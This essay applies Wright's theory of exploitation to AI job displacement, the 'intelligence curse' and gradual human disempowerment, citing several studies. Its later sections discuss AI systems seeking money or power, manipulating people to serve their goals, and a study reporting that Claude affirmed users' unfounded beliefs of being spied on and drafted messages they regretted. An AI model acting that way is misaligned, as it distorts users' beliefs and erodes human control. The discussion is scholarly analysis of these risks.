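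## Workers who are no longer needed

Erik Olin Wright separates exploitation from other economic oppression by whether the oppressor still needs the people it oppresses. A landlord who overcharges still needs tenants, and a factory owner who underpays still needs workers, but a company that has replaced its staff with AI no longer needs them.

Wright, in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, sets three conditions for one group to exploit another:

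1. Dependence: the exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
2. Exclusion: this is so because the exploited have no access to some productive resource, such as land or machinery.
3. Appropriation: the exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them take the fruits of the exploited people's labour.

If only dependence and exclusion hold, the result may be what Wright calls non-exploitative economic oppression. One group still prospers because another is deprived, but does not live off the other's work.

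### Settlers and mine owners

Wright compares European settlers in North America and South Africa. In both places, they prospered by keeping indigenous people off the land. In South Africa they also relied on indigenous people's labour, first on farms and later in mines. In North America they generally did not, because they wanted the land and had little use for the people who lived on it.

In Wright's view, this is why settlers in North America could respond to resistance with genocide. He recalls the American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and observes that nobody has a similar saying about workers or slaves. A slaveholder may want docile slaves, but he gets nothing from them if they are dead.

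Being needed also gives people some power. In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, Wright (2004) points out that workers always keep some control over how hard they work. Employers therefore have to pay for supervision or give workers reasons to cooperate, such as a chance of promotion. They may also pay more than it takes to fill a job, so that workers have something to lose if they are caught shirking. People whose labour nobody wants can't win these concessions by working more slowly.

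Aage Sørensen, the sociologist whose theory Wright was criticising, saw no need for the appropriation condition. Settlers and Native Americans already had opposed interests, so he asked what a transfer of labour would add. Wright answers that such conflicts develop very differently when one side does not need the other. This is a good reason to distinguish the two situations, but it does not by itself justify reserving the word "exploitation" for one of them. Sørensen's own definition, however, is based on income above what perfect competition would allow, and has the strange result that workers who receive a high minimum wage count as exploiters.

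Being needed gives workers only limited protection. A mine owner who needs 500 miners and has 5,000 applicants can treat any one miner badly. People whom no employer needs may have other protection. Most pensioners do little paid work, but they can vote, and the law entitles many of them to an income.

### When AI takes over the work

Suppose an insurance company has 100 claims clerks, each of whom costs it $50,000 a year. It replaces 90 of them with an AI system that costs $500,000 a year, saving $4 million a year.

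Wright applies the dependence condition to ownership, not to the dismissal. Like Roemer, he asks whether the people without property would gain, and the owners lose, if the two groups shared it. If the clerks owned part of the company, they would get some of the $4 million and the present owners would get less. The gain may not depend on the dismissal leaving the clerks worse off, because the company would save just as much if all 90 found better jobs the next day.

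| Group | Are others better off because they are deprived? | What do they have no access to? | Do others take their labour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous miners in South Africa | Yes | Land | Yes |
| Native Americans | Yes | Land | Generally not |
| Clerks with jobs | Yes, by the ownership test | The company's capital | Yes |
| Clerks whom AI has replaced | Yes, by the ownership test | The company's capital, including the AI | Not any more |

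On Wright's account, the company exploited the clerks while they had jobs, even if they earned a decent salary, and it stops exploiting the 90 when it dismisses them. They are then like the farmers outside the automated corn factory. If they never find other work, they suffer what Young calls marginalization.

Calling the claims clerks oppressed takes a further argument. Anyone who owns no shares in the company would gain from getting some, including a dentist with no connection to the clerks. The clerks have a much stronger complaint than the dentist if they have lost their only means of living and society offers them no other. If they get generous redundancy pay and have good jobs to go to, it is hard to see them as oppressed.

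Wright used similar terms for the poorest people in American cities, who he thought were economically oppressed but not consistently exploited. In his view, the rich would be materially better off if these people disappeared, and society deals with them by building prisons and cordoning off their neighbourhoods. Like the 90 clerks, they can't go on strike because they have no work to withhold, so their main power is to disrupt consumption, especially through crime.

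### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends this worry from companies to states. It concerns AI that can do practically any job a person can. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten a government's hold on power, by voting or rebelling. The essays describe how AI could weaken both:

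1. Companies stop hiring beginners and later dismiss more senior staff, because AI does the work more cheaply.
2. People without wages pay little tax and buy little, so governments and companies come to earn their money from AI instead.
3. Spending on schools and roads no longer pays for itself by making people more productive.
4. People who earn nothing have little to bargain with, so they can't easily insist on this spending.

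Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government would have no financial reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine fear this could lead to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

The idea is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who sells oil abroad does not need an educated population to tax.

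But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries got slightly more than $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

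Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found the oil.

Rulers who do not need people's work are free to neglect them, but do not always do so. Drago and Laine accept this, but they think few countries could copy Norway and that a ruler can take back concessions once the threat of revolt has passed. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts much harder. This seems to be their best argument that AI could be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs soldiers and officials, who may change sides, while AI might do their jobs too.

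When the series appeared on an online forum, one commenter doubted the usual account of the resource curse and objected that Norway and the Congo, two of the series' examples, differ in too many other ways. The criticism of that pair is fair, though Oman and Equatorial Guinea are better matched. The authors replied by citing research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. Another commenter thought that economic incentives work slowly and that coups, propaganda or AI-assisted lobbying were more urgent dangers. The authors answered that slow pressures can take effect suddenly in a crisis, and that coups and AI-assisted lobbying become much easier once people no longer matter to the economy. They agreed that propaganda is a separate danger, which the essays mention only in passing.

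The analogy has another weak point. Oil makes a ruler rich because people elsewhere earn money and spend it on fuel. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it is less clear who would buy its output. Drago and Laine suggest that the economy could serve the aims of states, companies and very rich people, with little need for other consumers. This is possible, but it would be a far bigger change than any oil state has undergone.

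On Wright's account, most of what they describe is oppression without exploitation, because the people in power gain from controlling a resource and want nothing from everyone else. The case is more complicated if the resource partly belongs to everyone else. A president who pockets the income from a nation's oil takes something from its citizens without using their labour, which is more like robbery than exploitation.

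### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet made a large part of the population unnecessary. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of economy-wide job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

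If employment of young people in the less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 110, a gap of 19 percent would put it at about 89 in the exposed ones. This would not mean that companies had dismissed 19 percent of their young staff. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer beginners, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The article also lists the researchers' own caveats. The researchers describe a pattern but do not prove that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began to open before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll data than in some national surveys.

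SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included people outside the official count who said they wanted a job. These findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a café lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI without adding to unemployment.

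At most, then, some companies need fewer beginners than they used to. The charge of exploitation is harder to support here than it was for the claims clerks, who had worked for the company, because someone who has never had a job has never had an employer who could exploit them.

### Whether employers profit from joblessness

Marx called unemployed and underemployed people a reserve army of labour. In *Reply to Wolff on Class*, published in Dollars & Sense, the economist Robert Pollin explains that this army is useful to employers because it keeps workers' bargaining power weak and makes them compete for scarce jobs. If so, displaced workers might be part of a system of exploitation even though nobody employs them.

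Suppose the call centres in a town employ 100 people at a fair wage of $20 an hour. As AI takes over more calls, the people who lose their jobs compete for the remaining jobs, and the wage falls.

| People still employed | Hourly wage | Employers' hourly gain from the lower wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $0 |
| 60 | $17 | $180 |
| 10 | $12 | $80 |
| 0 | None | $0 |

The last column leaves out what employers save by having fewer staff. When 60 people still have jobs, each loses $3 an hour and the employers gain $180 an hour, so there is a good case that the employers exploit these 60. The other 40 get no wage and do no work, and help the employers only by being available for hire. Their availability becomes less valuable as AI improves, and it is worth nothing when the call centres need nobody.

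Wright tests whether low-skilled workers with high union wages exploit the unemployed by imagining that the unemployed disappear, for instance by emigrating. The workers would if anything be better off, so they do not exploit the unemployed, though the unemployed may still be oppressed. By the same test, the call centres would be worse off if the 40 left town, because they would have to raise wages again. They therefore need the jobless, unlike the settlers in North America, who did not need Native Americans. But they need only the presence of the jobless, not their labour, so the appropriation condition still fails.

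The answer may change if one looks at people's lives over a longer time. *When Exclusion Replaces Exploitation*, an essay on unemployment and the left, explains that Marx saw workers as one population whose members kept moving in and out of work, not as separate groups of employed and jobless people. A woman who loses her call-centre job in March and gets another in June at $17 an hour is exploited in June, partly because she and others were out of work in the spring.

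This is much less true of people who are out of work for years. The same essay reports that in Germany, barely 10 percent of the population accounted for 70 percent of all periods of unemployment between 1975 and 2004. If AI made some people's skills permanently worthless, they would be more like these Germans than like the woman in the call centre. Their joblessness might still lower other people's wages, but they would never get the badly paid job in which an employer could exploit them.

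Sometimes an agent may also be behind the unemployment. Alan Budd, whom the essay describes as Margaret Thatcher's chief economic adviser, wondered in 1992 whether her government had used the fight against inflation as a cover for using unemployment to weaken the working class. A government that did this to raise employers' profits would be helping them exploit people, but the people exploited would still be those with jobs. A company that buys AI to cut its own costs need not have any such plan.

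There is little sign so far that young people's difficulties have lowered pay. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found changes mainly in employment rather than compensation. Wages may take longer to adjust, but for now the reserve-army argument describes a possible effect of AI on wages more than an observed one.

### Whether training an AI on people's work exploits them

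AI companies have trained their models on enormous amounts of writing, pictures and code, and paid nothing to most of the people who made them. If a model can replace translators because it learned from their translations, its owners have arguably taken the translators' labour after all. All three of Wright's conditions would then hold.

The argument has some force, because Wright counts taking the products of people's labour as a way of taking the labour. The translators also need not have dealt with the company, which is a difficulty for accounts that look for exploitation in direct interactions. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), for instance, includes exploitation among the harmful forms that interactions between AI systems and the people they affect can take, but a translator may lose her clients to a model she has never used.

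But the people whose work trained the models are not always the people who lose their jobs:

| | Loses work to AI | Keeps her work, or has retired |
|---|---|---|
| Her work helped to train the model | A translator with 20 years of published work | A retired translator |
| Her work did not help | A graduate who has just qualified as a translator | A dentist who has never published anything |

If using the translations without payment was exploitation, the company exploited both the experienced translator and the retired one. It did so when it trained the model, perhaps years before anyone lost a client, and arguably still does as long as it profits from the model. The graduate has no such complaint, although she may never get to work as a translator. This is awkward for the argument, because the evidence of lost work is strongest for young people starting out, who have had the least time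 to produce anything for a model to learn from.

The two losses also differ greatly in size. If a fair payment for all the training material were $10 billion, and 500 million people had contributed equally, each would be owed $20. A translator whose income has fallen by $30,000 could accept the $20 and still have nearly all of her complaint. The charge of exploitation is more plausible for the contributors as a group, as Benn and Lazar argued about personal data, because the model would be impossible without them. But a payment to the whole group would go mostly to people who had not lost their jobs.

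It is also debatable whether the contributors were exploited. Someone who copies a book without permission takes its author's work, but does not obviously take advantage of any weakness in her position. One could reply that the companies did take advantage of the writers' weak position, since millions of scattered writers could not bargain together and most did not know that anyone would use their work this way.

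Even if the appropriation condition holds, the contributors may not get the protection that Wright thought came with it. Settlers who took over fields that Native Americans had cleared benefited from that labour, but did not need the Native Americans afterwards. An AI company that has finished training a model can similarly do without the translators. If it needs new translations every year, the translators have some of the power that workers have, because they can refuse to supply them without a fair licence fee. Otherwise, they can only ask for compensation for what the company has already used.

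### Whether it is worse not to be exploited

The British economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that people whom capitalists exploit are far less miserable than people whom nobody exploits. She was criticising Marx's theory of value, as Jim Devine points out in a post to an economics mailing list, although people often quote the remark as a joke against capitalism. She had in mind people in South-East Asia and the Caribbean who were eager to work for capitalists, and she thought their eagerness made it confusing to call their work exploitation.

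One can accept her comparison without sharing her doubts about the word, because exploitation can benefit both sides. Wright makes this point when he quotes a version of the remark. Suppose a fair wage is $8 an hour, and an employer pays one worker $3 while another person can find no work. The worker earns $3 an hour more than the jobless person and $5 an hour less than she should.

Robinson therefore ranks the two people by how badly off they are, not by how badly anyone has treated them. The employer who pays $3 may seriously wrong the worker, while perhaps nobody in particular has wronged the jobless person. The fact that the worker is better off does not mean the employer has done nothing wrong, and the jobless person has no less of a claim to help even if nobody has wronged them. If anything, a government with money for only one of them should probably help the person who has nothing.

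The ranking also depends on people needing wages to live. If the 90 claims clerks each received $50,000 a year from a public fund like Norway's, most of them might be glad that nobody needed their work. Few would want their old jobs back at $3 an hour, though they could still miss their colleagues and the feeling of being useful, and they would have reason to worry about who controlled the fund.

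## The gradual loss of human influence to AI

A public fund would protect the displaced claims clerks only while they had some say over the people running it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose such influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans the change. Their argument resembles the one about the intelligence curse but goes further, because in their worst case the owners and rulers lose control as well.

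### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do this partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people's work and thinking.
3. AI that can replace people weakens both kinds of influence.
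4. Where institutions already reward conduct that is bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, wages and other pay for work have stayed at about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Rulers depend on people too, since even an oil state needs soldiers.

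Earlier machines also replaced workers, but people could usually move to tasks the machines couldn't do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may be different because it can increasingly do both.

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they decline to judge whether today's institutions are just. Exploitation and oppression are both forms of injustice, so it doesn't follow from their argument alone that anyone would suffer either. A club's members can lose control of it because they stopped coming to meetings, without anyone treating them unfairly.

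### Why people might not stop it

Suppose ten banks use AI to decide who gets a loan, and each pays staff to review the decisions, which adds $300 to the cost of each loan. One bank drops the review and cuts its charges by $200 per loan. Customers switch to it, and the other banks have to follow or lose business. Eventually nobody at any bank reviews the decisions, and competition may have led the banks to pass most of the savings on to borrowers.

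Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states, because a country that insists on human decisions in defence or economic planning may fall behind its rivals. They cite MacInnes and others, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Expecting change can also speed it up. If students think AI will take over translation, fewer train as translators, and companies then need AI more.

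Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to prevent government intervention, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Even a well-meant remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on the state's payments, and the state no longer needs their taxes. A state that controls culture to protect people from AI propaganda would gain power over what voters believe.

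This is a serious objection to relying on redistribution alone, but it doesn't show that redistribution must fail. Rulers with similar sources of money can treat people very differently, as those of Oman and Equatorial Guinea did. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still prevent the outcome, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

### Getting richer while losing influence

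Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, of which 80 goes to people and 20 to building and running machines. After years of growth, the total is 2,000 and people get 160. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 80 percent to 8. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. In the same economy, AI-run companies might bid up the price of land and energy until everything people buy costs four times as much. An income of 160 would then buy only what 40 bought at the start.

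| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well but control a shrinking share of resources | People can hardly afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art thrives at the edge of a culture that AI mostly makes | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services are good and elections continue, but votes change little | People live under laws they can't understand and can't resist |

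Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible loss of cultural influence to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. The comparison shows how a culture can flourish while losing influence. It is less helpful on the question of perpetrators, because gradual disempowerment might happen without anything like a conquest.

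### How the answers change over time

The answers to the four questions depend on how far the process has gone. At first, most people may gain. Borrowers get cheaper loans, patients get quicker diagnoses, and the owners of AI companies make large profits. Wages may even rise for a while. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, they grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

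The people who gain at this point are mostly the same people who are losing influence, and the gain comes mainly from work done by machines. A borrower who gets a cheaper loan, for example, belongs to both groups, and it would be odd to say that she is exploiting herself. Some employers, however, may exploit the workers they still have.

Later, the gains may go only to a few people who own the AI systems or control the government. If they need nobody else's work, they may be oppressing other people without exploiting them, in Wright's sense. They can still exploit people who have something worth taking. For example, an owner with a monopoly on medical AI could charge patients most of their savings. Once the savings run out, the exploitation ends, even though the patients are worse off than before.

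Even the owners may lose control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison of these owners to the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner might approve whatever her AI advisers recommend because she can't follow their reasoning, while AI-run companies trade mainly with each other. No human would then gain from everyone's loss of influence.

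| | Most people gain | A few people gain | No human gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gain come from those harmed? | Mostly not | Partly, while they have something to give | There is no human gain |
| Does an agent take it? | Sometimes, as when an employer underpays | Yes, where owners charge unfair prices or seize public wealth | Only if an AI system can |
| Is anyone to blame? | Perhaps those who ignore a risk they could foresee | Those who use their power to shut others out | Perhaps only people who acted earlier |
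| Most plausible description | A shared gain at a cost in influence | Oppression, with some exploitation | Oppression, or a loss of control that is neither |

Even if a company sold the same AI system on the same terms throughout, the right description of what was happening would change. Blame is also hard to match with harm, because people are best able to prevent the outcome when they have little to complain about.

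### Whether a company, an economy or an AI can exploit people

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents whose responsibility is more than the sum of their members'. A company can weigh its options, make a decision and later reverse it. If 200 employees each do a small part of a harmful project and none sees the whole, their individual blame may add up to too little for the harm done. List calls this a responsibility gap, and holding the company responsible can sometimes close it. Governments can make and reverse decisions too, so both companies and states can plausibly exploit people.

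An economy has no procedure for deciding anything. It can look as if it does, because markets often adapt in ways that get around controls. *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from this observation and from phrases such as "prices found another way". Suppose a city caps rents and landlords start charging large fees for keys. Each landlord wants more money, and that is enough to explain the fees. Bacteria also adapt to antibiotics without any colony deciding to do so. Adaptation alone therefore does not make an economy an agent, and an economy can harm people without taking advantage of them.

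AI systems are a more difficult case. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers systems that choose actions because they promote some goal. Such a system might seek money, since money helps with almost any goal. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably but thinks the possibility deserves attention. One objection is that nothing can really have goals unless it cares how things turn out. Bales thinks it is unclear whether future systems could care, or would need to.

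To exploit people, an AI system would also have to gain something. A company gains when it has more money for its own purposes, even though it feels nothing. By that standard, an AI system that controlled money and pursued its own goals could gain too. To be blameworthy, it would presumably also have to understand moral reasons and be able to act on them.

Even then, AI would exploit people only if it benefited from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare powerless humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they can't understand. But the farm needs its cattle, whereas people whom AI did not need would be more like deer in a forest that a farmer clears to grow wheat. Exploitation better describes another possibility the paper raises, in which AI systems manipulate people into serving the systems' goals, for instance by persuading millions to campaign for a law. AI systems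 might therefore exploit people even after every human had stopped benefiting, but only as long as people remained useful to them.

### Gaining from people who are not yet born

Some of those who profit from AI may be dead by the time other people lose their influence. Brouwer (2025), in *Exploiting Posterity*, quotes Vrousalis's reason for denying that people can exploit a generation they never overlap with: "Labour and effortful contribution do not flow backwards in time." Brouwer replies that a generation in between can connect the two by paying the earlier generation and then collecting from the later one, much as pension systems do.

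Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion a year, but investors expect it to earn $10 billion a year in 40 years, when nobody will be able to manage without its systems. That expectation raises the share price today, so a founder who sells her shares now receives in advance part of what people not yet born will have to pay.

Mulkeen (2023) argues in *Intergenerational Exploitation* that public debt can be exploitative in a similar way. In her example, a democracy borrows £500 billion to pay for a pandemic, pensions and welfare, and leaves much of the repayment to people who are young or not yet born. Critics could say this is more like theft, since the young never agreed to it. Someone who leaves a restaurant without paying wrongs the friends who must cover the bill, but does not exploit them.

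Mulkeen answers that younger people do get something in return, such as vaccines and a healthier economy, and tacitly consent by staying in the country and accepting these benefits. She considers David Hume's objection that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule just by not jumping overboard. She replies that people can consent without a reasonable alternative, as patients do when only an amputation will save them. This is not entirely convincing, because the surgeon asks the patient before operating. On her account, the older generation exploits the younger if it leaves debts larger than the benefits it passes on, and if its members fail to do their share to put this right.

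She treats jobs differently. Brian, a graduate, can find only a six-month unpaid internship with Carl, and works three other jobs to pay his rent. Older people may have maintained the institutions that make good jobs scarce, but Carl is the one exploiting him. Carl may himself have little choice if he wants to stay in business.

Mulkeen explains what is wrong with unfair debts by using Warren Quinn's distinction between people who are merely in someone's way and people whom someone uses as an opportunity. A drunk driver would prefer an empty road, but someone who kills for organs needs a victim. An older generation that borrows likewise needs younger people to repay the loan. Most people who benefit from AI now don't need later generations in this way. A patient who gets a quicker diagnosis today would get it even if nobody were born after 2050. She may be helping to leave later people without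 influence, but she isn't using them. The founder who sells her shares comes much closer to exploitation, especially if she designed the company's products to make people dependent on them.

It is also hard to say that AI will make most people alive in 2150 worse off than they would otherwise have been, if their lives are worth living. AI will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most of these people would never have existed if history had gone differently. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, argues that people can still exploit their successors by taking more than a fair share. He imagines a pill that makes sex more enjoyable but causes the child to be born without a thumb. Pausing to take the pill changes which child the parents conceive, so this child could not have been born with both thumbs. Rendall still thinks the mother who takes it gets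 more than her share at the child's expense.

If Rendall is right, people in 2150 could have a complaint even though they owe their existence to AI. They would still have to show that earlier people took too much. That would be easy if the people of 2150 were poor, but much harder if they were ten times richer than their ancestors and lacked only influence.

### Oppression without a privileged group

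Young's idea of powerlessness fits citizens whose votes no longer affect what their government does. The privileged group that Young expects as their counterpart is harder to find. A few owners can fill that role while they are in charge. If they lose control too, no privileged human group remains, and there is no human beneficiary of the kind Cudd requires.

The AI systems might count as the privileged group, but only if they have interests of their own. A chess program that always wins isn't privileged, because it has no interests that winning could serve.

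Perhaps oppression does not require a privileged group. Imagine a village whose long-dead founders made rules that nobody may change. The rules forbid everyone, including the village head, to leave the valley or choose their own work, and nobody benefits from them. It still seems natural to call the villagers oppressed, even though, unlike Sandy in the city with the pointless fire rule, they have no better-off neighbours to compare themselves with.

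The village rules seem unjust because people made them, the villagers could live well without them, and they block choices everyone should be free to make. Human institutions could oppress all of humanity in the same way if they kept everyone from governing themselves. A disease that left everyone too ill to govern would have a similar effect, but it would be a disaster rather than an injustice. The case for oppression therefore depends less on finding someone who benefited than on showing that people had a claim to the influence they lost and that social arrangements denied it to them.

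### A loss of control that is neither

People might lose some of their influence through choices they had every right to make. Suppose the speakers of a small language gradually switch to a larger one, without pressure from anyone, because it helps them find work and friends. After three generations nobody speaks the old language, and many of the grandchildren regret it. The community has lost something valuable, but nobody has exploited or oppressed it. (Real languages have often died out in much less innocent ways.) People could lose control of their civilisation like this if they freely handed one decision after another to AI systems that treated them well.

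Bales has a useful word for such a loss. He distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but disenfranchisement could also happen slowly, and to people who live comfortably. The term covers only a loss of influence by humanity as a whole. Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if one person controlled all the AI systems and everyone else had no say. That situation is much better described as oppression.

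A single voter among 40 million has almost no influence now, but she belongs to a public that can dismiss a government or ban a dangerous product. If people lost that collective power to AI, they might not miss it until something went badly wrong and nobody could correct it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could even end in human extinction. It would be just as serious if it counted as neither exploitation nor oppression.

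The comparison with the small language also has limits. A bank that drops its human reviewers because a rival has done so is not choosing to give up control as freely as a family chooses a language. Some people may also be working to bring about the change.

### The people who choose to build AI

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the loss of human influence as an equilibrium that rational institutions reach without malice. One objection is that this description hides the people who decide to build AI systems, sell them and give them authority. Company boards approve budgets and release dates. If a board knows that a product will help remove people from important decisions and sells it anyway, it can't reasonably say that nobody is responsible.

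Companies usually reply, as the garment factory owner does, that competition leaves them no choice. This is partly true, particularly for small companies, but it does not excuse a company for opposing rules that would also bind its rivals. If the ten banks wanted to keep human reviewers but couldn't afford to do it alone, they should welcome a law requiring every bank to have them, and a bank that lobbies against such a law can't blame competition alone.

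Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have an incentive to resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits. Lobbying against such regulation would be close to what Wenner and Gray call stage setting, and in McKeown's terms it would make the injustice avoidable or even deliberate.

Competition is a better excuse for governments, since none can make laws for the whole world. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Even so, a government can propose a treaty, and a country with a large lead has more room to slow down than those trying to catch up.

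A developer can be to blame for people's loss of influence without exploiting them. Suppose an executive sells AI to government departments, knowing it will make elections almost meaningless. Her profit comes from the departments' budgets and would be just as large if citizens kept their influence. She seriously wrongs the citizens, but she probably does not exploit them unless she also overcharges them as taxpayers or profits from their new dependence.

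### What a study of AI conversations found

Developers also decide how their systems treat the people who use them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

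The study, published in January 2026, concerns individuals. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

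The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts what a person really values, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
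| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude assured users that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted sending them. Such cases are rare, but at the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

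In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Ordinary exploitation could arise from this if a company trained its assistant to win approval, profited from lonely or distressed users who kept coming back, and left them less able to run their own lives. Sharma and colleagues do not show that any company does this. They tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

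The study can't show whether whole societies are losing influence. It covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow what happens to a person over months. In more than 500,000 rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why, but one possible reason is that different kinds of users had started leaving ratings.

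Individual and collective disempowerment can also occur separately. A claims clerk who loses her job to AI may understand what has happened and write an angry letter to her representative in her own words. No assistant has misled her, but she has lost economic power. Sharma and colleagues agree that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion in individual conversations.

They do suggest one connection, which is that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the AI users' work reflects their own values less. An official who approves 50 AI-drafted decisions a day without really reading them could be part of such a change. She might never appear in the study's figures, since she may have no false beliefs and no regrets.
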